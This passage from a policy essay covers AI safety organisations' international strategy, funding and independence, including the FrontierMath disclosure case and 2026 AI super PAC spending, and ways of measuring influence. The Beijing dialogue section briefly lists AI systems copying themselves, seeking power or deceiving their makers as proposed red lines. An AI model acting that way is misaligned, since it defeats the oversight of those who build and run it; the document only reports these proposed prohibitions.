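An AI treaty would also depend much more than the mine ban on which countries joined. When Mozambique gave up mines, its people became safer whether or not China signed. If a hundred countries without a frontier developer renounced frontier training, the number of dangerous models would not change.

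The landmine treaty could also work with little verification. Some governments wanted an elaborate inspection system, but the Red Cross urged them not to let that dispute delay the basic ban. It pointed out that earlier bans on particular weapons had worked fairly well without inspections. A country could tolerate some cheating by a neighbour because a few thousand hidden mines would not decide a war. By contrast, governments that regard frontier AI as decisive will not stop training it just because they trust others to do the same, and a forbidden training run can look much like permitted work from outside the data centre.

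Finally, generals had substitutes for mines, whereas American and Chinese leaders treat frontier AI as central to their countries' wealth and security. The landmine campaign's method therefore suits narrower AI rules better, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, because governments give up less by complying.

### Scientists who talk before their governments do

If Washington and Beijing can block any limit on training, an organisation can try to reach both through people they listen to. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists for this purpose. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. A small non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organised later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

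Each meeting produces a short statement. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. The Venice statement of September 2024 called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies and fund research into verification.

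These statements bind nobody, and their content was not entirely new, since Anthropic's first policy had covered self-replication six months before the Beijing meeting. The statements' value depends on who signs them. Xue Lan, for example, leads an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so he can raise ideas where no Western non-profit would be heard. It is hard to know from outside whether he or anyone else has changed a Chinese decision this way.

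People who organise such talks often have the Cold War in mind. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how a group of American scientists and strategists supplied the ideas behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

The group included physicists who had worked on wartime weapons and economists such as Thomas Schelling at RAND, which was close to the air force. They reasoned that neither side would start a nuclear war if both could retaliate after being hit. A good missile defence could then be dangerous, because a country that expected to survive retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The two sides therefore shared an interest in staying vulnerable, an idea that many officers found odd.

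Adler traces the idea to experts who worked it out among themselves in the 1950s and around 1960. Some of them then advised presidents. Jerome Wiesner, who became John F. Kennedy's science adviser, had concluded from an official study that no defence could really protect the American population in a global nuclear war. The American government eventually adopted the idea as its basis for negotiation, and it reached the Soviet side through official talks and scientists' meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the suggestion that defence could be harmful at a summit in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

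The Soviet Union also feared an expensive race that the Americans might win, so it could have accepted limits without believing any theory. Adler's study explains where the treaty's terms came from more convincingly than it explains why Moscow agreed to them. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Safety organisations can probably learn most from the order of events. The arms controllers won over one superpower before the two negotiated, and talks with foreign scientists helped spread an idea that was gaining official support at home. Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions that found common ground against rival schools of thought, but they also shared basic beliefs about nuclear war and a policy project. A movement can therefore probably tolerate some internal disagreement, but not about its main aim. Many of the arms controllers also had government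 posts and security clearances, which few people in AI safety organisations have.

### An expert report and the summits around it

Governments at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The printed list of nominators includes China but not the United States, though it is not presented as complete.

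About 30 civil-society organisations reviewed a draft, including GovAI, SaferAI, RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute, as did 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reviewers can only suggest changes, because the independent writing team has full discretion over the content. Safety organisations have more influence when their staff join the writing team. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI was a chapter lead, and the writing group included people from Apollo Research, GovAI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Yao and Zhang, who helped start the dialogues, were senior advisers.

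The report makes no policy recommendations, which is partly why so many governments can support it. But officials who rely on it will read mostly about the dangers that safety organisations worry about, because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier and leaves out bias, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered.

Some of the safety organisations' vocabulary has reached governments. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praises dangerous capability thresholds and "'if-then' safety commitments", the structure METR proposed to companies in 2023. He also asks for fair access to compute, which matters much more to most governments than thresholds do.

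The summits have moved towards those governments' interests. Bletchley was an AI safety summit, Paris in February 2025 was an "action" summit, and India's in 2026 was an "impact" summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration at Paris. Each host chooses the agenda, so an organisation that succeeds at one summit has to start persuading the next host almost immediately. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments, and no later summit has done as much for frontier safety.

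### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced a *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in a speech at the United Nations. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre had organised it. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and some senior staff of frontier developers. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. The call gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to decide the full list.

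Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht suspects that most powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of the call. The call's supporters answer that it gives governments a framework to adopt once the public demands action, much as the policy entrepreneurs Kingdon describes keep a proposal ready. Leicht does not think any amount of public attention would lead Washington to let other countries dictate its AI policy.

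The red lines call gave governments about 15 months to reach an agreement, slightly longer than the landmine treaty took after the Ottawa conference. But the landmine campaign already had the support of some 50 governments and a host for the signing, and Austria produced a draft within weeks. The red lines call had famous signatories but no draft text for diplomats to amend. Persuading one respected foreign ministry to write one would probably have helped it more than another hundred signatures.

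### The dispute over middle powers

Many safety organisations hope that middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and the larger European countries can restrain the United States and China, which have far larger AI industries. They argue that developers want to sell in these countries and depend on their supply chains, and that these countries can host talks that neither superpower would trust the other to run.

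Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists what Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American AI industry, including wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print chips. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that South Korea, Singapore and India could gain influence by certifying AI systems. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so governments rely on audits and certificates, which gives authority to whoever runs the checks. A country with technical skill and ties to both superpowers could certify systems that neither would accept on the other's word.

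Leicht thinks safety organisations misjudge both the leverage and the interests of middle powers. A developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help, and middle powers fear retaliation. He says foreign rules worked better when mid-level officials could write them with few politicians watching, which is no longer possible for AI. He cites a paper by ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture as the only honest account of what middle powers would have to do to force change. On his reading, they would have to threaten an ally's critical digital infrastructure, and each would be tempted to defect.

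He adds that these governments want growth, security and independence, and have little left for a global mission. If a safety group asks them to use up their influence in Washington on frontier rules but hesitates to support new data centres at home, it will look as if it works for someone else. Opponents in America can also call safety rules a European import. He wants organisations in middle powers to help with defences against misuse and with the economic shock of AI, and thinks this would earn them a hearing on other questions. He would still keep some groups working on global rules.

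Brookings is closer to his view than its list of assets might suggest. It warns against using those assets to apply pressure, because Washington could respond by restricting exports of advanced chips. As an example of dependence, it describes an American order in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it had to suspend the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

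Joining an international AI forum can now mean siding with the United States or China. In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. According to a draft American letter, which Reuters reported and Brookings discusses, governments cannot combine Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain initiative, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Nobody has confirmed that the State Department sent the letter, but a middle power invited to join a new AI safety body would have to consider how Washington might react.

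### What Europe's rules show

The European Union is the best test of these claims because it has a large market and has passed a law. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the accompanying code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. To keep their access to the European market, most American developers accepted written duties that their federal government had not imposed.

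Leicht concedes that the safety chapter puts the law into practice very effectively. But he doubts that Europe would enforce it against a developer that strongly objected, and thinks it adds too little to California's SB 53 to justify the effort. The second criticism is weaker than it looks because Europe's code came first, and OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the code in place of the state's own rules. California might have passed much the same law without Europe's example, but companies were evidently treating the code as a standard.

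His doubt about enforcement is harder to answer. The European AI Office could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so it has had little time to show what it will do. The EU has also postponed the part of the law that covers high-risk uses of AI, partly because companies complained about the cost. A company that dislikes a rule can release its product in Europe late or not at all, as several have done, and European customers then complain to their politicians.

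Control over supply chains has had even less effect on safety. The Netherlands restricted sales of its most advanced chip-making machines to China, but under American pressure and for American strategic reasons. No middle power has withheld a component to get a safer model. The evidence so far favours the supporters on disclosure, testing and hosting talks, but it favours Leicht on measures that would stop a developer from training or releasing a model it considers vital.

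### Choosing a forum

An organisation can compare forums by asking who can block a decision, whether outsiders may speak or draft text, what the result obliges anyone to do, and how long the process takes.

| Forum | Who can block | Role for organisations | What binds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference, such as the 1995–96 mines review | Any member | Observe and lobby | A treaty or protocol, for states that ratify it | Eight months, without a ban |
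| Breakaway treaty, such as the landmine ban | More than a third of the voting states | Help plan, comment on drafts, observe | The treaty, for members, who can leave | 14 months from challenge to signing |
| UN General Assembly resolution | A majority | Find a state to propose it | Usually nothing | Months, once it has a sponsor |
| EU code of practice | The Commission; any developer can decline to sign | Comment; individual experts draft | The underlying law | About ten months, after years spent on the law |
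| *International AI Safety Report* | Nobody outside the writing team | Write and review | Nothing | About a year per edition |
| Unofficial dialogue | Any participant, by refusing to sign | Organise and draft | Nothing | Days for a statement, perhaps a decade for a policy |

Forums that let organisations help draft texts tend to produce non-binding ones, while states make the final decisions in forums that produce binding agreements. An organisation that works in only one kind of forum will either write texts that have no effect or enter negotiations with nothing to propose. The arms controllers developed an idea in the open forums and waited for a government to take it into binding negotiations.

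Any member's right to block an agreement in a consensus forum deserves the most attention. Leaving such a forum made sense for landmines because the states that left could solve much of the problem by themselves. Any AI proposal can be tested in the same way, by asking what it would achieve if every willing government adopted it and the United States and China ignored it. A common format for reporting AI accidents would still be useful to the countries that shared it, so a breakaway group of 40 governments could start one next year. A cap on training would accomplish almost nothing without the United States and China, so an organisation that wants one should probably focus on the people who advise those two governments.

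## Taking money without losing independence

Persuading advisers to two governments can take years and requires funding. Much of the money in AI safety comes from people who made fortunes in technology, and some comes from the staff, founders and investors of the companies that safety organisations are trying to influence.

### Dependence without a bribe

Donors seldom have to ask for anything to influence what an organisation publishes. Suppose an institute has enough money for 14 months and gets 60% of its income from a foundation whose main benefactor owns shares in a developer. The director is deciding whether to publish a harsh report on that developer. Nobody at the foundation has mentioned the subject, and its staff might welcome the report, but the director cannot be sure and has 20 salaries to pay. The director could soften the title or delay the report by a month without anyone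 outside noticing. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to see its models has the same worry about losing access.

Staff have their own reasons to be tactful. A researcher who hopes to work at a developer next year, for much higher pay, may not want their name on a report that criticises it. Social ties have a similar effect, because people dislike accusing their friends' employer of recklessness. Holden Karnofsky's career shows how close these ties can be. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board, helped METR word its proposal for scaling policies, and then joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. None of this was secret or improper, but a critic of Anthropic who applied for a grant in those years would have known about these ties.

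The best evidence that funding can bias results without anyone faking them comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers on drug and device studies and found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference. Part of it may arise because companies sponsor trials of the products most likely to succeed. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI evaluations.

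### What co-optation looks like

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, the sociologist Philip Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In the informal kind, an organisation quietly shares real power with outsiders who are strong enough to hurt it. The Authority let agricultural colleges and the Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, shape its farm programme. It gained local allies, but it took their side against other federal farm agencies and gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. In the formal kind, outsiders get visible seats and some of the administrative work, but the organisation still makes the decisions.

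Developers seldom need to share real power with a safety organisation, so formal co-optation is the greater danger. An advisory seat alone does not prove co-optation, because the adviser may be changing the company. The evidence is stronger if an organisation drops a demand after getting a seat or a grant, while similar organisations without one keep making it. It would also be suspicious if an organisation criticised only its sponsor's competitors, or could not name a decision that its advice had changed. METR's record is mixed, since it criticised Anthropic's risk report but admitted that worry about future invitations had influenced its report on OpenAI's breach.

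### Where the money comes from

Three large funders and a growing group of individual donors support much of the field.

| Funder | Main source of its money | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype | Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and invested early in DeepMind |
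| Future of Life Institute, which also makes grants | A 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, worth about $665 million on paper | Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015 |
| Founders and staff of developers | Salaries and shares | They work for the companies or own part of them |

Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, more than any other funder. When a funder that large refuses a grant, smaller donors may also be put off because they assume it had a good reason. Open Philanthropy's preferences also shape the field. Former staff of the Center for AI Policy partly blamed its closure on donors who preferred research to lobbying.

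A field that depends on a few funders can also lose a lot of money at once. The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, had committed about $160 million to various causes by September 2022. Two months later his exchange collapsed, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees worried that they might have to return money they had already spent.

Anthropic's co-founders and staff could become the next large source of funding. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's stock market listing will eventually make it easy for both groups to sell shares. Some of them care a great deal about AI safety and would probably fund critics of the company. But organisations that rely on their donations would lose income if Anthropic's share price fell, including when one of their own reports caused the fall.

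### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a note to the FrontierMath paper acknowledging OpenAI's support in creating the benchmark.

OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see a large share of them with their solutions. In January 2025 a contractor complained on a web forum that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

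Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. Epoch later tested the public version of o3, and it scored about 10%, but OpenAI had announced its result for an earlier version, probably with more computing power and on a different selection of problems. The secrecy still did harm, because readers who saw the announced score in December could not allow for the sponsor's access to the answers, and mathematicians had no chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI.

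Epoch then disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell future contributors at the start about funding, data access and intended uses. It also withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on these 50, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the answers. For a harder set of 50 problems, which OpenAI also funded, Epoch withheld the solutions to 20. Twenty problems provide only a rough check, because a model that can solve 30% of such problems will often score anywhere between 20% and 40% on a sample of that size.

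### Paid fellows in Congress

Members of Congress have small staffs and few technical experts, so many accept fellows whose salaries an outside organisation pays. Fellows may write briefings, prepare questions for hearings and help draft bills, and they often find permanent jobs in government afterwards.

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) examined the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, largely with Open Philanthropy's money. Critics feared that the fellows would draw legislators' attention away from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and steer them towards licensing rules that might protect the leading developers. Horizon replied that its donors did not choose the placements and that it did not tell fellows what to think.

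The practice predates Horizon, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run congressional fellowships since 1973. Politico later reported that AI companies and their suppliers, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, were funding a group of AI fellows through the AAAS. Safety funders can therefore argue that without their fellows, Congress would depend more on industry-funded ones. But both kinds of fellow raise the same problem, because a donor who gives no instructions can still decide which subjects Congress has free experts on. A programme can reduce this influence by taking money from donors who disagree with one another and publishing each fellow's placement and sponsor. Barring fellows from working on bills their sponsor lobbies for would be safer still, but it would rule out some of the work congressional offices most want from them.

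### The 2026 election

In the 2026 US midterms, AI regulation was contested by two networks of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal races. Leading the Future wanted light rules and one federal framework that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. According to Transformer's *Leading the Future*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave the first network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it another $25 million between them. The AI companies stress that they are independent of both networks, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

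Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the other network. Anthropic (2026) said in July that the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", but it had not mentioned this restriction when it announced its first gift in February. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with campaign finance law. By then, much of the press had assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaign advertisements, which probably made Public First look like a stronger opponent than it was.

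The restricted money could still help the campaign. Tax rules bar such a non-profit from making electioneering its main activity, which usually means keeping it below half of all spending. Each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on public education therefore lets the non-profit spend nearly a dollar from other donors on elections. Public education and electioneering are also hard to tell apart. One of the group's advertisements said New Jersey needed "leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him, which does not necessarily count as electioneering.

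According to NDTV Profit, Public First has spent over $63 million in total, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Federal filings show much less. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* lists $18.5 million in independent expenditures (spending on messages for or against a candidate, without coordination with a campaign) by Public First's Democratic arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists $7.9 million by its Republican arm. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $37.3 million for the other network.

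| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $26.4 million | $37.3 million |
| Difference | About $37 million | About $17 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $15.0 million for him | $8.2 million against him |
| Backed candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

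The safety network appears to have spent more according to the reported totals, but the industry network appears to have spent more according to the filings. Both sets of figures could be right, because they cover different things. For example, Public First passed $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which is not a federal election.

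Most of the remaining difference probably went on staff and on "issue ads", which praise or criticise candidates without telling anyone how to vote. According to NOTUS, a non-profit running such ads has to report only its total income to the tax authorities once a year and does not have to name its donors. Outsiders cannot check either network's total until those reports appear.

### What the spending bought

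Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the June primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress by 35% to 39%, although his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. More than half of Public First's independent expenditures went to this race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the result was not a vote against regulation. It also does not show that Leading the Future's attacks worked. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the network's silence about the result suggested it did not believe its attacks had worked.

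The defeat also helped the losing side raise money. By 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the recent donations to anger at the industry's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected.

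The win rates of 59% and 85% are a poor measure of either network's influence. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. It would win about 43 of the 48 races on average, even if its advertisements changed no votes. Leading the Future spread its money widely, including to many candidates in safe seats, so its 41 wins are not impressive. It lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage says it picked.

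Public First's results mostly followed the parties' fortunes in a Democratic wave, with its Democrats winning and most of its Republicans losing. A better measure would compare each candidate's result with what polls or past voting predicted before the spending began. The general election offers little data for this comparison. A week before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

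Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. But election results would not show the influence an industry gains through a few friendly legislators in key positions. Those few may be enough to block a law, whereas its supporters have to get it through both chambers and past the president.

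### Whose interests Public First serves

Public First trains no models, but it is well funded. Its reported spending is more than twice what METR, the Future of Life Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk together spend in a year. It still had far less money than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election. In Long's terms it has derivative power, because much of its strength comes from a developer and that developer's staff. Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that Public First's lead super PAC had raised by September, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Transformer's *Public First*.

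Anthropic's critics say it wants regulation to hinder competitors, while the company says its concern about safety is authentic (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, 2026). Both could be right, because compulsory testing would protect the public and would also cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that does not yet test its models. The tighter controls on chip exports that Anthropic supports would hold back its Chinese competitors regardless of their safety practices. Motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to ask what Public First does when its interests and Anthropic's differ.

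Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First and leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, has publicly opposed pre-emption, although Anthropic, his largest known donor, included it in its draft federal bill. This is some evidence of his independence. Public First would face a harder test if it had to decide whether to support a candidate whose bill would delay one of Anthropic's models.

The undisclosed donors are a separate problem. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. But Axios reported the same total before Anthropic's second gift, so the company's share may be nearer 40%. Either way, the public does not know who gave most of the rest. A group that wants developers to be more open would be more convincing if it named its own large donors.

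### OpenAI's subpoenas

An organisation's funding can also give an opponent a reason to investigate it. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits, including Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and ignoring one can lead to penalties.

Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August with a demand for his private messages about SB 53, including any with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics and suggest that Musk was behind them. Encode denied that Musk funded it and refused to hand over the messages. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objections.

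Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. He said that when an organisation joins a lawsuit, it is normal to ask who funds it and whether it is working with the other side, and that subpoenas are a routine way to find out.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about Musk's money, but much weaker for requests for messages about a state bill that Musk's lawsuit did not concern. The Midas Project had also not joined the case. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair did not seem great. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers afterwards declined to cover his organisation. A large company can therefore harm a small critic even if no court orders the critic to produce a document.

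### Safeguards and what they cost

A cap on each donor's share of income limits the harm one donor can do by leaving. With a cap of 25%, an organisation needs three dollars from other sources for every dollar a donor gives, so one that has raised $900,000 elsewhere could accept only $300,000 of a $2 million offer. A young organisation can hardly afford to turn down that much, so it might start with a cap of 60% and lower it over several years. Saving a year's expenses also helps, because it gives the director time to look for another donor if one leaves over an unwelcome report.

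Refusing company money, as METR does, is simpler to explain and check. Extending the rule to anyone who owns part of a developer would be very expensive, since it would exclude Tallinn and Moskovitz. An organisation could instead accept money from such donors up to a lower cap, disclose their holdings, and ask for several years' funding in advance so that the donors cannot withdraw it after a critical report.

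Publishing a contract lets readers judge it. Epoch would have avoided most of its trouble if it had been free to publish who paid for FrontierMath and who could see the answers. Some sponsors will refuse to allow this, and an organisation should probably decline their money, since a sponsor who insists on secrecy is asking it to mislead its readers.

A ban on holding shares in frontier developers removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it discourages the people who know most about those companies from joining. A former Anthropic engineer might have to give up shares worth many times a non-profit salary. Organisations can make the ban easier to accept by giving new staff a fixed period to sell and by letting staff hold broad index funds.

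Recusal is a less demanding safeguard. Someone whose partner works at a developer, or who has applied for a job there, takes no part in judging that developer. This works well in an institute with 50 researchers, but in a team of six, two recusals can remove the only people who understand the system under review. The organisation may then have to borrow a reviewer from elsewhere or decline the work.

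## Judging whether influence occurred

Donors who want to know what their money changed usually have to ask the organisation that spent it. Its annual report will describe the bills that passed in more detail than those that failed. Staff may also overstate their influence without being dishonest, since people who have worked on a clause for a year can easily believe it exists because of them.

Organisations sometimes understate their influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a group may do this to avoid provoking its opponents into organising. Officials often insist that no outsider influences them, though they may also thank an organisation in a speech because they give up nothing by doing so.

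American agencies must consider and respond to public comments on proposed rules, a duty whose history Levin (2025) traces in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. A reply therefore shows little except that the agency obeyed the law. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, and Love thinks they did so to build a record that would hold up in court.

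Even when the text changes, many actors may have pushed the same way, or the agency may have changed its mind on its own. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) followed 12,243 separate duties through rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69% of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, but also 51.5% of the others. Most of the revised duties had drawn no comment. Within a single rulemaking, the link between comments and revision was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Environmental rules may differ from AI rules, but an organisation that got a change it requested should consider how often text changes without any request.

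### Three ways to measure influence

Preference attainment compares what a group wanted with what it got. Suppose an organisation wants developers to report serious incidents within 3 days, the first draft of a bill gives them 30, and the law gives them 15. The gap between the organisation's preferred deadline and the actual one has shrunk from 27 days in the draft to 12 in the law.

Researchers can use this method without seeing any lobbying, so it can detect the influence of a private phone call as well as a public campaign. They can also apply it to dozens of laws, where errors in single cases may cancel out. But another group, or an accident that frightened the legislature, might be the reason for the 15-day deadline. And if the bill had started at 15 days and stayed there, the method would have found no influence, even if the organisation had stopped a trade association from getting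 60 days. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success depend on whether researchers consider what would apply if no decision were made. Without this bill there might be no deadline, so even 30 days would be a gain for the organisation.

The result also depends on what the organisation says it wants. A group can improve its score by asking only for what companies already do, while one with extreme demands can score badly despite moving the outcome a long way. Dür describes a version of the method that ranks actors by how close their positions were to the final decision. For the 1992 climate convention, it rated the United States as much less influential than the European Union or Japan, and he suspects that a bias against extreme positions explains why. PauseAI would have the same problem, since almost any law would fall far short of its demand for a halt.

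Attributed influence means asking people who was influential. It is the simplest of the three methods, and respondents can consider lobbying, publicity, elections and private contacts together. For example, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed more than 400 non-governmental organisations for *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2015) to find out what makes their lobbying effective. However, such surveys measure perceptions. Dür found that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists complained about each other's influence on European trade policy. Asking experts does not entirely solve the problem, because they may remember only a few famous cases or repeat earlier studies.

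Process tracing follows the steps from an organisation's action to the decision, using drafts, emails, meeting records and interviews. In one well-known study, Maria Green Cowles argued that a group of leading industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty intended to complete Europe's internal market. She showed that the group had access to the main decision-makers, that its ideas appeared in their decisions, and that its activity coincided with the revival of European integration.

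The method can reveal how influence worked and test other explanations, but it needs evidence for every step. If the crucial conversation took place in private, a strict researcher may conclude that it had no effect. Researchers also disagree about how much success counts as influence. A forum of oil companies successfully opposed a proposed European fund to compensate for oil pollution, yet a researcher who studied the case judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that got what it wanted should count as highly influential.

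He thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so it makes sense to combine them. Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren designed a procedure that compares a group's own account with those of other participants and then with the researcher's analysis. If the three disagree, the researcher still has to decide which to believe, but the disagreement shows where to look for more evidence.

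### Betsill and Corell's framework

In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001), Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell wanted to stop researchers from mistaking an organisation's activity for influence. They argue that influence occurs when a non-governmental organisation intentionally passes on information that changes how negotiators behave. They recommend collecting several types of evidence from different sources, because it is easy to credit the wrong cause when a result has many possible causes.

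Rietig (2011), in *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors*, describes a later version with five indicators. Three concern the negotiations: how participants understand the issue, what gets on the agenda, and what positions the key actors take. The other two concern the procedural and substantive parts of the final agreement. The researcher traces each indicator to contacts between the organisation and governments, then asks what would have happened without those contacts.

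| Influence | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|
| Low | The organisation tried to influence the negotiations but did not succeed on any indicator |
| Medium | It shaped some part of the process, but nothing links it to the outcome |
| High | It shaped the process, and evidence links its participation to the outcome |

On this scale, the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI would probably rate medium, since political leaders repeated its language but nobody has tied a particular rule to it. The landmine campaign would rate high, because campaigners asked negotiators to delete the word "primarily" and the treaty left it out. The scale measures how well the evidence connects an organisation to an outcome. It doesn't measure how much the outcome matters, so a campaign that removed one adverb could get the same rating as one that secured a treaty.

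Rietig used the framework to study academics at the 2009 climate negotiations, and concluded that they had the most influence before a government settled its national position. The negotiations also show why influence on the process may not last. Diplomats had spent weeks preparing a long text, but at Copenhagen heads of state put it aside and a small group of countries wrote a new one. An adviser who had improved a paragraph of the old text would have influenced the process, but that text was never adopted.

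### A process-tracing calculation

Researchers can quantify the strength of a causal claim with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence. In an invented example, an organisation sends a legislator a draft, and the law that follows contains a similar clause. Before examining the text, an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that the draft caused the clause.

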